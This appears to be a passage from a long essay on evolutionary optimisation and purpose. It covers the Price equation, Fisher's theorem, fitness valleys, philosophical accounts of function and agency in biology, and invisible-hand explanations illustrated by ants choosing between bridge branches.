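Here z is the trait and Δz̄ is the change in its average from parents to offspring. Relative fitness, w, is scaled so that its average is 1, and Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and the average of its offspring. The first term is the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second is the average of Δz, weighted by the parents' fitness. Gardner calls the first term selection and the second transmission.

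If every A in the bacteria example has the value 1 and every B the value 0, the average is A's share. In the first generation the selection term is 0.099 percentage points. If As always produce As, the transmission term is zero and A's share rises to 1.099%, as before. If instead a tenth of A's offspring mutate back into Bs, the transmission term is −0.110 points and A's share falls to 0.989%. A's share then keeps falling, even though selection favours A in every generation.

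For inherited differences, Gardner rewrites the selection term as the variance of the inherited trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fit line relating fitness to that trait. If either is zero, selection changes nothing. This expression combines Darwin's conditions that a trait must vary, be heritable and correlate with reproductive success.

The Price equation cannot be false, because it only rearranges the definition of a change in an average. It uses the number of offspring that individuals actually had, so if a flood happens to drown mostly Bs, the covariance will be positive even if A has no advantage. To predict that A will keep spreading, we need to know its expected rate of reproduction, which the equation doesn't provide.

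### Fisher's theorem

The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher had already asked what happens when the trait is fitness itself. His "fundamental theorem of natural selection" is, in symbols,

change in mean fitness due to natural selection = Var(g),

where g is the inherited part of an individual's fitness, found by adding up the average effects of its genes. A variance is never negative, so this part of the change never lowers mean fitness. The theorem also explains the shape of A's rise. The variance is about 25 times larger when the two variants are equally common than when A is at 1%. Accordingly, A gains about 0.1 percentage points in the first generation and about 2.4 points in a generation near the middle.

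Populations do not always get fitter. According to Gardner, biologists at first accepted uncritically that they do, then rejected the idea decades later when simple models showed mean fitness falling. Price eventually worked out that Fisher had meant only the part of the change in mean fitness due to selection, and had put everything else under the heading "deterioration of the environment".

Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, shows that when a population changes continuously, the rate of change of its mean fitness is the sum of two terms. One comes from the changing shares of the variants and equals the variance in fitness. The other comes from changes in the variants' fitnesses and vanishes only in special cases, such as when every variant's fitness is constant. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, derived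 a formula for the total change in mean fitness, which needs extra terms for mutation and for selection that favours intermediate values of a trait.

Price and others have found Fisher's partial result disappointing. Gardner thinks it is important because it isolates the process responsible for adaptation. He has a point, but a theorem about one contribution to a change doesn't show whether the whole change is an improvement.

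### One formula for evolution, belief and gradient descent

Frank derives a broader formula from the Price equation, which he calls the force-metric-bias law:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

θ is the thing that changes, such as a population's average traits or a program's current guess. The *force*, f, is the slope of performance, which gives the direction of improvement. The *metric*, M, rescales the movement in each direction. The *bias*, b, covers changes that don't come directly from the force, such as momentum left over from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise.

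| Process | What supplies the force | What supplies the metric |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | How steeply fitness rises with each trait | How much the traits vary, and vary together, in the population |
| Bayesian updating | How well each hypothesis predicted the new data | How widely belief is spread over the hypotheses |
| Gradient descent | The slope of the function at the current guess | The step size |

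The program that finds the square root of 2 is a simple case, with no bias or noise. At a guess of 1, the force is 4 and the metric is 0.001, so the guess moves by 0.004.

*Bayesian updating*, which means revising the probability of a hypothesis in proportion to how well it predicted the evidence, matches selection exactly. Suppose someone gives a hypothesis a 1% chance of being true, and each new observation is 1.1 times as likely under that hypothesis as under its only rival. After 97 observations, its probability is above 99%. The calculation is the same as for the bacteria, with probabilities instead of population shares and predictive success instead of reproduction.

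The formula implies that a population with no variation in some direction can't evolve in that direction, however large the benefit would be, because M is zero there. Frank also notes that strong selection uses up the variation it depends on, so evolution slows until mutation supplies more. CMA-ES, an optimisation method that tests guesses scattered around its current best one, is designed to avoid this by keeping the guesses spread widely enough.

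The formula shared by evolution and gradient descent doesn't show that evolution has a purpose, even though people use gradient descent on purpose. Frank describes the law as "not an empirical hypothesis" and, when he derives it, as simply a way of dividing a change into parts, so it can't be used to establish what any change is for.

The same algebra applies to things nobody considers purposeful. Frank (2026) shows in *Causal attribution by the chain rule* that Fisher's theorem and the Price equation rest on the rule for splitting the change in a product into two terms. Economists use that rule to divide a wage gap between two groups into a part due to differences in education and a part due to differences in how much education raises pay. Demographers use it to compare death rates.

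Baez showed that selection equations can describe any set of positive quantities whose rates of change depend only on their current values, if we define each quantity's "fitness" as its rate of change divided by its size. For example, when water drains from an upper tank into a lower one, the lower tank is fitter, and its share of the water rises towards 100%.

Gradient descent and natural selection both climb a slope of performance, which the water tanks don't, but the two slopes have different origins. In gradient descent, a programmer supplies the function before the first step, and anyone can read it in the code. In evolution, the slope summarises which individuals happened to reproduce, and it can change as the population changes. Frank draws a similar distinction between algorithms that start with a rule and calculate the result, and the Price equation, which starts with the result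 and defines the rule from it. The shared mathematics is a good reason to borrow techniques between fields, and to treat the training of AI systems as a kind of selection for some purposes, but it doesn't settle whether anyone or anything set the target.

### When selection makes everyone worse off

The A bacteria had the same advantage however common they were. But a variant's success often depends on what others in the population are doing, and in those cases selection can lower the population's average fitness.

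In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two individuals meet and each either cooperates or defects. Suppose the payoff is the number of offspring. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If p is the share of cooperators and pairs form at random, then on average

- a cooperator gets 3p,
- a defector gets 5p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 4p,
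- the population as a whole gets 1 + 3p − p².

A defector always does better than a cooperator, by 1 + p. But the population's average is 3 when everyone cooperates and 1 when everyone defects, and it falls steadily in between. Starting with 1% defectors, the replicator equation gives:

| Generation | Share of cooperators | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 2.99 |
| 5 | 88% | 2.87 |
| 8 | 58% | 2.40 |
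| 10 | 25% | 1.70 |
| 13 | 0.2% | 1.01 |

Fisher's theorem holds throughout. In the first generation, defectors increase from 1% to 1.66% of the population. If the two types kept their original payoffs, this would raise the mean payoff by 0.013. But everyone now meets fewer cooperators, which lowers the mean by 0.020, so overall it falls by 0.007.

Defecting is also the stable outcome. Van Cleve (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, explains that a strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, once nearly everyone follows it, any rare alternative does worse. In this game, a lone cooperator among defectors gets 0 while each defector gets 1, so cooperation can't spread.

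Gardner discusses a similar example, in which selfishness spreads and mean fitness falls. He doesn't regard it as a problem for his view, because he argues that adaptation was never supposed to work for the good of the species. Individuals do better by being selfish, which correctly predicts that selfishness will increase, but each individual still ends up with a third of what it would have had if everyone had cooperated. Whether that correct prediction justifies treating an organism as a maximising agent is a separate question. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* (Crewe, Gratwick and Grafen, 2017) extends the analogy between organisms and maximising agents to fluctuating populations.

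The result also depends on who meets whom. Suppose each individual meets its own type with probability r, and otherwise meets someone at random. With the same payoffs, cooperators then do better whenever r is above one half, whatever their current share, and selection drives the mean up towards 3. Interaction between relatives can have this effect, because relatives tend to carry the same genes. For such cases, Gardner replaces ordinary fitness with *inclusive fitness*, which counts an individual's effects on its relatives in proportion to how closely related they are. So the same game can end with the best or the worst average, and nothing in the population responds to the average in either case.

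### Is anything always maximised?

One could still argue that selection maximises something, provided we choose the right quantity. In *Towards the Construction of a Mathematically Rigorous Framework*, Kuzenkov and Morozov (2019) point out that modellers have used many quantities, including growth rate and the ratio of food intake to mortality, which can give conflicting predictions. They propose ranking strategies by their long-run results. One strategy is fitter than a second if the second's numbers eventually become negligible relative to the first's, and fitness is any score that agrees with this ranking.

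Under this definition, selection maximises fitness, but only because the definition guarantees it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defectors have the highest fitness because they are the ones left at the end.

Even this kind of score doesn't always exist. Kuzenkov and Morozov give the example of three species. When only two are present, the first drives out the second, the second drives out the third, and the third drives out the first, so no score can rank all three. When all three are present, each settles at a third of the population. That mixture is a target set in Flint's sense, since the population returns to it, but it isn't the top of any ranking of the species.

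Sexual reproduction causes a different problem by breaking up successful combinations of genes. Suppose one gene makes a molecular lock and another makes its key, and each comes in a round and a square version. Individuals with a matching pair have fitness 1, and those with a mismatch have fitness 0.5. Half the population is round-round and half is square-square, so mean fitness is 1. If they mate at random and the two genes are inherited independently, half of all matings are between the two kinds, and half of the offspring of those matings are mismatched. A quarter of the next generation is therefore mismatched, and mean fitness drops to 0.875. Van Cleve counts this reshuffling, known as *recombination*, among the ways population geneticists showed that mean fitness can fall.

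### A harmful first step

The replicator equation uses only the fitness that each variant has now. A variant therefore gets no credit for what it might lead to.

In a hypothetical population with fitness 1, three mutations are possible. Mutation X lowers fitness to 0.95. Mutation Y helps only individuals that already have X, and the two together raise fitness to 1.20. Mutation Z raises fitness to 1.05 on its own, but individuals that have it can't benefit from X and Y. Biologists call the drop to 0.95 on the way to 1.20 a *fitness valley*.

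A planner who knew these numbers would choose X and Y. Even if she could make only one change at a time and had to spend ten generations at 0.95 before getting Y, by the 18th generation her population would overtake one that had taken Z.

In a large population under selection, the opposite tends to happen. If 1% of individuals carry X, their share falls below 0.1% within 50 generations, unless Y appears first. If 1% carry Z, their share rises to 99% in 189 generations. The population then has a fitness of 1.05, and it can reach 1.20 only by first losing that gain.

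Such valleys occur in real molecules. *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?* gives the example of two nucleotides that interact in an RNA molecule. Changing one disrupts the interaction and lowers fitness, but changing both together can leave fitness intact.

### Crossing the valley anyway

Populations do sometimes get across, and they can do so without foresight. One way is *drift*, meaning random changes in how common a variant is. In a small population a harmful mutation can spread to everyone by luck, and the population can then continue from there. The Moran model gives these chances for a single carrier of X:

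| Population size | Chance that X takes over |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 8% |
| 100 | About 3 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | Less than 1 in 10²³ |

Drift therefore soon becomes an unrealistic route across the valley as the population grows. But large populations can also cross by *stochastic tunnelling*. X never becomes common, but a few carriers are around at any time, and one of them may acquire Y before its line dies out. The difference from drift, according to *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (2019), is that most of the population never enters the valley.

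*Deterministic and stochastic regimes of asexual evolution on rugged fitness landscapes* gives the rate of tunnelling as the product of three factors. To estimate them for our example, suppose there are a million individuals and each mutation occurs in one birth in a million.

1. About one new carrier of X appears per generation, and its line lasts about 20 generations, so there are about 20 carriers at any time.
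2. The chance that one of them produces a descendant with Y is 20 in a million per generation.
3. About one in five of the resulting lines survives and takes over, because its advantage is 20%.

The result is 4 in a million per generation, which means an average wait of about 250,000 generations. A successful line with Z takes about 20 generations to appear on average, so Z will almost certainly win.

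Suppose instead that there are ten billion individuals, a realistic number for bacteria. Mutations then arise 10,000 times as often, so once carriers of X have built up, the wait for X and Y together shrinks to about 25 generations. Z would need more than 200 generations to spread to even half the population. The line with both X and Y therefore appears before Z can take over, and it wins because it is fitter. Selection produces the outcome the planner would have chosen, without any more foresight than it had in the smaller population.

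These figures are rough, but the pattern agrees with the literature. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (2014) models populations that can evolve through either an immediately beneficial mutation or a better pair of mutations, the first of which is harmful. It also finds that, in large populations, successful pairs arise while the first mutation is still rare. *The pace of evolution across fitness valleys* (2010) finds that, in a population of N individuals, both routes occur when the mutation rate is between 1/N² and 1/N, and tunnelling becomes almost certain at higher rates. *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism* finds that populations cross valleys more readily if genetically identical individuals differ in fitness.

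### What would point to a planner?

A close fit between parts and function doesn't show that there is an optimiser, because accumulated selection produces such fits. Recovery from damage doesn't show it either, as in the tree example. Even a sacrifice now for a later benefit can be misleading evidence. A squirrel that buries nuts in autumn spends energy months before it gains anything. But, as with Mayr's warbler, the ancestors that prepared for winter left more offspring, so selection can produce preparation for events that keep recurring.

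Preparation for something new would be better evidence. If an organism had an intricate organ that took a lot of resources to grow and maintain but was useful only in conditions none of its ancestors had met, selection for that use could not explain the organ. We would still have to check whether it had once been useful for something else.

A crossed valley can also be evidence of planning, but only after we work out how long an unplanned crossing would take. In a population of ten billion, crossing a valley with one harmful step is weak evidence. But suppose the change needed two harmful steps in a row, each leaving its carriers 5% less fit than the original population, before a third mutation brought the benefit. The extra step makes the wait about 50,000 times longer, or more than a million generations. If such a change appeared in a laboratory culture after a few hundred generations,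 it would be reasonable to suspect that somebody had engineered it.

The calculation holds only if the intermediate steps were harmful. They may have been useful in an earlier environment, or learning may have made them beneficial, as in Hinton and Nowlan's model. Nobody has measured the fitness of the intermediates for most of evolutionary history, so a biologist who can't think of a route where each step raised fitness hasn't shown that none existed.

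The intermediate forms might be more revealing than the final result. A plant breeder who wants X and Y together can keep a weak strain with X in a greenhouse, protect it from competition, and wait for Y. The strain would then be far more common than its fitness and mutation rate could explain. Selection on past success can't account for this effort, because the benefit it is meant to produce has never yet occurred.

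The absence of these signs doesn't rule out a planner. Some planners look only one step ahead, and others get what they want by setting up a selection process and letting it run. Dawkins knew which line he wanted, but his program reached it through small changes, each an improvement when it was made.

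## Whether evolution or its products have goals

Biologists say that a heart is for pumping blood and that a swallow flies south to escape the cold. Some also say that evolution "chose" the swallow's long wings. These remarks attribute a purpose to an organ, a goal to an animal and an aim to evolution itself, and an argument for one may not support the others.

### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. In his 1973 paper *Functions*, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they make a noise. The sun warms the Earth, but that isn't why it's there, so warming the Earth isn't its function.

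Wright's definition counts too many things as functions. In a counterexample from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, a scientist notices a leak in a hose carrying chlorine, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak persists because it releases gas, and the release of gas is a result of the leak, yet nobody would call releasing gas the leak's function.

Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) avoids the problem by requiring a history of copying. A heart is for pumping because there are hearts now only as a result of earlier hearts, whose pumping helped their owners survive and reproduce. The leak has no such ancestors. Philosophers call this view the *selected-effects* account of function. According to Veit's *Agential thinking* (2021), philosophers of biology now widely agree that this account makes talk of a trait's purpose more than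 a metaphor.

On this account, a thing can have a purpose that nobody intended. The heart exists because of the effects earlier hearts had, whereas the watch in Paley's example existed because a watchmaker intended it to. The account also allows for a thing to fail at its purpose, since a heart too diseased to pump is still for pumping.

The main objection to the selected-effects account concerns the first useful instance of a trait. Suppose a mutation gives one fish a protein that stops its blood from freezing, just as the sea turns colder. The protein keeps the fish alive, but on this account it has no function, because no earlier copy ever helped a fish. Some generations later, the protein does the same job in the fish's descendants and now has a function. It seems odd that a molecule could acquire a function without any change in what it does.

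A defender can reply that the first protein was useful but was there because of a copying error, not because it was useful. This seems right if a trait's function is meant to explain why the trait exists. But then we can't discover a trait's function just by examining how it works today. Some philosophers prefer to define function by what a trait now contributes to survival. By that definition the first protein has a function, but that function doesn't explain why the protein is there.

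A function is not the same as a goal, either. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) points out that we can ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Only activities and the organisms that carry them out can have goals, and an activity's goal can still differ from its function. Wright's example was plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Experiments with artificial lights can show that they are keeping the brightness around them roughly constant, so he called this the goal. He thought the function was to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha replies that the benefit probably has more to do with avoiding predators, but he accepts the distinction. The outcome that an animal's behaviour tracks may be only a stand-in for the outcome that made the behaviour spread.

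### Reasons that nobody had

A newly hatched cuckoo pushes its host's eggs out of the nest. There is a good reason to do this, because the foster parents will then bring all their food to the cuckoo. The chick doesn't know this reason, and neither did any of its ancestors. Dennett calls such a reason a *free-floating rationale*. It explains why the behaviour exists, although nothing represented it until a biologist worked it out. He thinks such reasons are everywhere in nature. In a passage that Veit quotes, he describes the living world as "utterly saturated with design, with purpose, with reasons".

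One can object that this is only a manner of speaking. Past cuckoos that pushed out eggs got more food and left more offspring, and citing a reason seems to add nothing to that explanation. Mayr took this view of his warbler. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg goes much further, arguing that physics has no place for purposes, so there are none in biology or even in human thought.

Dennett can answer that we can learn things from the rationale that we can't learn from a list of past cuckoos. It implies, for example, that pushing out eggs would bring little benefit if foster parents could easily feed a whole brood, so we should expect the habit to be rarer in birds whose hosts have plenty of food. A biologist who knew only which cuckoos had survived, and not why, would have no grounds to expect this.

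Much of the dispute comes from an ambiguity in the word "reason". A reason *why* something exists is part of its explanation, while a reason *for which* someone acts is something that person takes into account. The cuckoo's rationale is a real reason why the habit exists, because the extra food made it spread. But it isn't a reason for which the chick acts, since the chick would go on pushing even if the food supply changed tomorrow and the rationale disappeared.

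### The organism and Mother Nature

Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) examines what the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls "agential thinking", in which biologists describe evolution in terms of agents with goals and strategies. Wilson's review, also titled *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, singles out a simple distinction between two types of this thinking as especially important. In what Okasha calls type 1 thinking, the agent is a product of evolution, usually an organism, as when we say that a cactus grows spines to keep animals from eating it. In type 2 thinking, the agent is natural selection itself, often called Mother Nature, who picks good variants and throws out bad ones.

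Okasha defends type 1, which treats evolved organisms as agents, and largely rejects type 2, which treats selection itself as an agent. The two are easy to confuse, but a process without goals can produce things that behave as if they had them. The difference matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma population, where selection made everyone worse off. We correctly predict that each individual will defect if we treat it as an agent trying to have as many offspring as possible, but we wrongly predict cooperation if we treat selection as an agent trying to improve the population.

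If we described Mother Nature as short-sighted and indifferent to the average, she would favour whichever variant has more offspring now, and the prediction would be correct. But we would have had to work out the answer before deciding what she wanted, as with Dennett's lectern. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, sides with Okasha and considers type 2 thinking more harmful than useful, except perhaps for teaching, but notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended it.

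The risk with type 1 thinking is mistaking an explanation of why a behaviour evolved for an explanation of what happens in an animal's head. For example, worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and a biologist may say they want the colony to rear the queen's offspring instead. Okasha says the bee doesn't really want anything and is only following its hormones. The "goal" is the evolutionary function of the behaviour.

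Okasha thinks we would lose something if we talked only about functions and dropped goals. A function belongs to a single trait, whereas a goal belongs to the whole organism. Saying that a meerkat is trying to survive and reproduce means that its eyes, legs and alarm calls all evolved because they contributed to the same end. Okasha calls this *unity of purpose*, and the claim that an organism has it is factual and could be false. We can't tell from a list of each trait's function whether the traits serve the same end.

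### A fly that has no sons

In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a version of the X chromosome with genes that kill sperm carrying the Y. Normally, half of a male's sperm carry his X and produce daughters, and the other half carry his Y and produce sons. Males with the sperm-killing genes have only daughters, and they have far fewer working sperm than usual.

Suppose a normal male has 100 offspring and a male with the killer X has 80, because he can partly make up for the lost sperm. We can then count how many copies of each part of his genome reach the next generation.

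| Part of the male's genome | Copies passed on by a normal male | Copies passed on by a male with the killer X |
|---|---|---|
| X chromosome | 50 | 80 |
| Y chromosome | 50 | 0 |
| One copy of a gene on any other chromosome | 50 | 40 |

Some X chromosomes kill the sperm that carry a Y. If a male with such an X has 20% fewer offspring, but all of them inherit it rather than half, he passes it to 60% more offspring than he would an ordinary X. If the killer X has no effect in females, it will become about 18% more common each generation while it is rare, even though it reduces the number of offspring its male carriers have.

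There is no single good answer to what the fly is trying to achieve. Its wings, eyes and courtship all make sense as means of having more offspring, but its sperm production doesn't. Okasha says that a biologist who treats the fly as a fully unified agent "will not understand what they see".

As the killer X spreads, females come to outnumber males, which intensifies the conflict. Every offspring has one mother and one father, so if there are two females for each male, an average son will have twice as many offspring as an average daughter. A mutation on another chromosome that switched off the sperm killing would be passed on in 50 copies instead of 40, and half of those would be in sons, who have more offspring on average. Selection therefore favours both the mutation and any change to the X that gets round it. Biologists have found suppressors of this kind in other species of fruit fly.

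Treating the killer X as the real agent, with the goal of making more copies of itself, predicts the next few generations well. But if nothing held it back, it would spread until every male carried it. There would be no more sons, and the population would die out, along with the X. So if the X is an agent, it can't plan beyond the next generation.

Conflict can also come from outside the genome. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. It causes infected ants to climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp themselves to the tip, where a sheep may eat them. During the day the ants forage, which helps them survive, so an infected ant seems to have two incompatible goals.

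Most organisms have little internal conflict of this kind. Okasha lists several mechanisms that limit it, and treating an organism as one agent works because of them. One is fair meiosis, in which each chromosome of a pair has an equal chance of getting into a sperm or egg. When meiosis is fair, a gene usually spreads more only if its carrier reproduces more, which helps the carrier's other genes spread too.

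### How much disunity is too much?

Wilson objects that the condition is too strict as Okasha words it. If every trait must have evolved because it helped the organism's fitness, hardly any organism qualifies, because many species carry some genes that spread in other ways. Okasha does allow for minor conflict, but Wilson argues that with that allowance, a conflict no longer forces us to stop treating the organism as the agent.

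His example is a kind of male sterility in flowering plants. Mitochondria, the parts of the cell that release energy, have their own genes, and most plants pass these on through seeds and not pollen. Mitochondrial genes that stop a plant from making pollen can therefore spread, if the plant makes more seeds as a result. Okasha says that sterility can't be the plant's goal but can be a goal of the mitochondrial genes. Wilson replies that we could just as well say that the plant "tolerates" its mitochondria, or has decided to put up with them. People have conflicting goals too, and we still treat them as agents.

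Wilson is right that unity comes in degrees, but saying that the plant tolerates male sterility does little to justify treating it as one agent. We could say that an organism tolerates any harmful trait, so the description predicts nothing. The mitochondrial explanation predicts that genes for male sterility tend to be in the mitochondria and that genes that restore pollen tend to be elsewhere. That is a good reason to describe this trait at a different level while still treating the plant as one agent for most others.

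### When genes and groups qualify

Okasha, as Wilson reports, says that genes don't behave flexibly or pursue goals. The only basis for treating a gene as an agent is that some traits exist because they benefited the gene and not the organism. Wilson presses him on a harder case, the red fire ant. Workers with one genetic make-up at a location called Gp-9 kill queens with a different make-up there, which they probably recognise by smell. The killing helps one version of the gene against its rival, but whole ants do it. Wilson thinks we should move from the organism to the gene only when we have to, and that we may not have to here.

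For groups, Okasha again relies on unity of purpose. Members of a group often compete with one another, so he counts a group as an agent only if it is so integrated that it resembles a single organism. Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, likewise requires that selection within the group be absent or negligible, as it is when all the members are clones. The cells of a human body are roughly such a group. Gardner is happy to describe a white blood cell swallowing a bacterium either as the act of a cell or as part of the body's response, because both descriptions lead to the same predictions.

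Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, use a different test. They imagine moving something elsewhere in its normal environment. If it can maintain itself and multiply there, it is a candidate for having goals. Most organisms pass, as do many insect colonies, such as the hives that beekeepers move. A single human gene fails because it can't copy itself unless it is put back in the right place. But some stretches of DNA, called autonomous retrotransposons, pass within the cell because they carry the instructions for the enzymes that copy them.

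Under the relocation test, a chromosome is at best a candidate for having goals inside the nucleus, so the fly's killer X barely qualifies. Yet the killing evolved because it benefited the X. Something can benefit from a trait without being able to pursue anything, which is why the two approaches disagree. Okasha's approach identifies what a trait benefits, and the relocation test identifies what can keep itself going.

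### Grafen's maximising agent

In his *formal Darwinism* project, the biologist Alan Grafen has tried to express the comparison between organisms and agents mathematically. He describes an organism as if it were choosing from a set of possible traits to maximise some quantity. He describes selection as changes in gene frequencies, using the Price equation. His results link the two descriptions.

As an illustration, suppose that a bird can lay any number of eggs up to nine, and that each extra egg lowers every chick's chance of survival by 10 percentage points. With n eggs, the expected number of surviving chicks is n × (1 − n/10). This is 2.4 for four eggs, 2.5 for five and 2.4 for six, so the best choice is five. In this setting, Grafen's four links are as follows:

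- If every bird lays five eggs, there are no differences for selection to act on, and no mutant with another clutch size could spread.
- If every bird lays four, there are again no differences to act on, but a mutant that laid five would spread.
- If some birds lay four and others five, selection changes the frequency of each gene according to its covariance with the birds' relative success.
- If there are no differences to act on and no possible mutant could spread, every bird must be laying five.

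None of this implies that a population of birds laying four eggs will ever get to five. The right mutation might never occur, or might die out by chance. The links also depend on the assumption that genes are passed on fairly, which the killer X violates.

Genetics can keep a population from its optimum even when transmission is fair. Suppose the best clutch size is five eggs, and clutch size depends on one gene with two versions. Birds with two copies of one version lay four eggs, birds with two copies of the other lay six, and birds with one of each lay five. If they mate at random, selection brings both versions to 50% and holds them there. A quarter of the birds then lay four eggs, half lay five and a quarter lay six. The gene frequencies have stopped changing, but half the birds still miss the optimum because birds that lay five don't breed true. A population can therefore be stable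 without meeting the conditions of the fourth link. The example doesn't contradict that link, since the birds still differ in success.

For social behaviour, Grafen's agents maximise inclusive fitness, which also counts their effects on relatives. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, explains that this makes sense only under two further assumptions, that the effects individuals have on one another can be added up and that each effect depends only on the genes of the individual causing it. Alarm calls can break the second assumption. A bird that calls reveals its position to a predator, so it may gain less from other birds' calls. The benefit of a call then depends on the listener's genes as well as the caller's. Grafen admits that additivity is "not in general a realistic assumption".

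Birch thinks the assumptions are still reasonable approximations when mutations have small effects. If a mutation raises the chance of calling by 0.01, its direct effects are proportional to 0.01. The awkward effect, in which two birds both call slightly more often, is proportional to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, which is small enough to ignore. This defence of Grafen's analogy works only if complex traits evolve through many small changes, which is still debated.

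### A tool, or a claim about nature?

Woodford counts Grafen and Gardner among those who think that organisms really have purposes and that Darwin's theory tells us what they are. He calls this position *Darwinian teleological realism*. But in his reply to Okasha's book, Gardner gives a more practical defence. He argues that usefulness justifies a scientific concept, and that all models contain fictions. Biologists who study rabbit populations, for instance, let the number of rabbits be a fraction, or even a complex number, though nobody thinks that real populations have such sizes.

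Gardner thinks the agent is useful because we can't call a trait optimal without saying what it is best for. Once we name an agent and its goal, we can calculate the optimum and compare it with real animals. He adds that people are much better at solving problems about agents with goals than the same problems in terms of gene frequencies. This approach doesn't require a trait to be at its optimum. If scarcer food lowered the best clutch size from five to four, a biologist could predict that clutches will tend to be smaller where food is scarce, even if few birds lay exactly the best number.

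This is a good defence of the method, but Gardner also says that Fisher's fundamental theorem "reveals the identity" of the agent as the individual organism and shows that the organism's goal is to maximise its fitness. Veit quotes Okasha's reply that Gardner is reading his own agenda into Fisher. Okasha has the stronger case, because nothing in the theorem refers to agents. The theorem can help a biologist decide which quantity to put in an optimality model, but it can't show that an organism is trying to maximise that quantity.

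Birch distinguishes between adaptationism as a decision to study complex adaptations and adaptationism as a claim that selection reliably brings organisms close to an optimum. He does not object to the decision but is sceptical about the claim, because how far selection improves a trait depends on the stability of the environment, the strength of drift and the genetics of the trait. Biologists often assume that the genetics are simple, which is known as the *phenotypic gambit*, but Birch points out that this is only a starting point.

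He still allows a limited place for design language. If a complex trait evolved through many small improvements, there must be some standard by which they were improvements, and he thinks inclusive fitness is the right one. A change that helps a bird feed itself and a later change that helps it feed its sister's chicks can both count as improvements by this standard, even though the second might reduce the bird's own reproduction. But we can accept this standard without knowing how often improvement happens.

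Some biologists go further than Gardner or Birch and claim that organisms have a capacity for goal-directed activity that neither their physiology and development nor natural selection can explain. *Biological agency*, a critical review of this work, calls the idea "theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology". The case for agent models doesn't depend on this claim. If a field biologist predicts five eggs per nest and finds five, that is evidence that selection has brought the birds close to the optimum, but not that any bird compares clutch sizes. The same result could arise if clutch size is inherited and too many chicks die in nests with other clutch sizes.

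## Coordination without a planner in ant trails, markets and pricing software

Selection takes many generations to change a bird population's clutch size, but some outcomes that look planned form much faster. Ants can settle on one of two bridges within an hour, and traders in an auction can settle on a price within minutes. Each ant or trader responds only to local information.

### What an invisible-hand explanation has to do

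In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith describes merchants who invest at home for their own security and profit. Smith says an "invisible hand" leads each of them to promote "an end which was no part of his intention", namely the wealth of the country. Nozick (1994) generalises the idea in *Invisible-Hand Explanations*. An invisible-hand explanation shows how a pattern that seems to need conscious design can come from the interactions of agents who don't have the pattern in mind.

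One of his examples is the economist Carl Menger's account of money. In a barter economy, a shoemaker who wants bread may accept salt he doesn't need, because he expects the baker to take it. This makes salt easier to trade, so more people accept it. Eventually everyone does, and the town has a currency that nobody set out to create.

Such an explanation must identify steps that people would take for other reasons and show that these steps lead to the result. It isn't enough that nobody intended the result. Menger's account would fail if the shoemaker accepted salt because he wanted the town to have a currency. But someone may want the outcome without affecting it. Nozick imagines everyone aiming at a pattern that arises by a different route from the one they had in mind.

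He distinguishes two kinds of process. In a *filtering* process, something eliminates whatever doesn't fit the pattern, as selection does. In an *equilibrium* process, each part adjusts to its surroundings, which changes its neighbours' surroundings, until the adjustments together produce the pattern. He also stresses that the notion is descriptive, and that a pattern can arise this way and still be bad.

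The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit had drawn a similar distinction in 1978. Aggregate explanations show how many separate actions add up to a pattern, while evolutionary ones appeal to a process of selection. *The Invisible Hand And The Cunning Of Reason* (Ullmann-Margalit, 1997) argues that conservatives who use the invisible hand against social planners confuse the two. The warning is fair because showing that an institution arose without a plan doesn't show that it lasted because it was useful. *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (Curren, 1987) argues that aggregate explanations need dividing too, because explaining how a pattern began is different from explaining why a system tends to produce it.

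### Ants on a bridge

Argentine ants leave a chemical called a *pheromone* on the ground as they walk, and tend to follow paths where it is stronger. Jean-Louis Deneubourg and his colleagues tested the effect by connecting a nest to a food source with a bridge that had two branches of equal length. The ants used both branches at first, but by chance a few more took one of them. That branch then had more pheromone, which attracted more ants, and eventually nearly all of them used it. Over many repetitions, the ants settled on each branch about half the time (Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle, 2006, *Ant Colony Optimization*).

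The researchers modelled this with a formula for the next ant's choice. If A ants have used the first branch and B ants have used the second, the chance that the next ant takes the first is

(A + k)ʰ / ((A + k)ʰ + (B + k)ʰ).

Simulations matched the experiments well when k was about 20 and h was about 2. The larger k is, the more ants have to cross before their trail makes much difference.

| Ants so far on the first branch | Ants so far on the second branch | Chance that the next ant takes the first |
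|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 59% |
| 60 | 20 | 80% |
| 200 | 40 | 93% |

The exponent h determines how strongly a lead reinforces itself. Suppose thousands of ants have crossed and 60% of them used the first branch. If h were 1, the next ant would have about a 60% chance of taking that branch, so the split would tend to stay where it was. With h at 2, the chance is 69%, so the lead grows.

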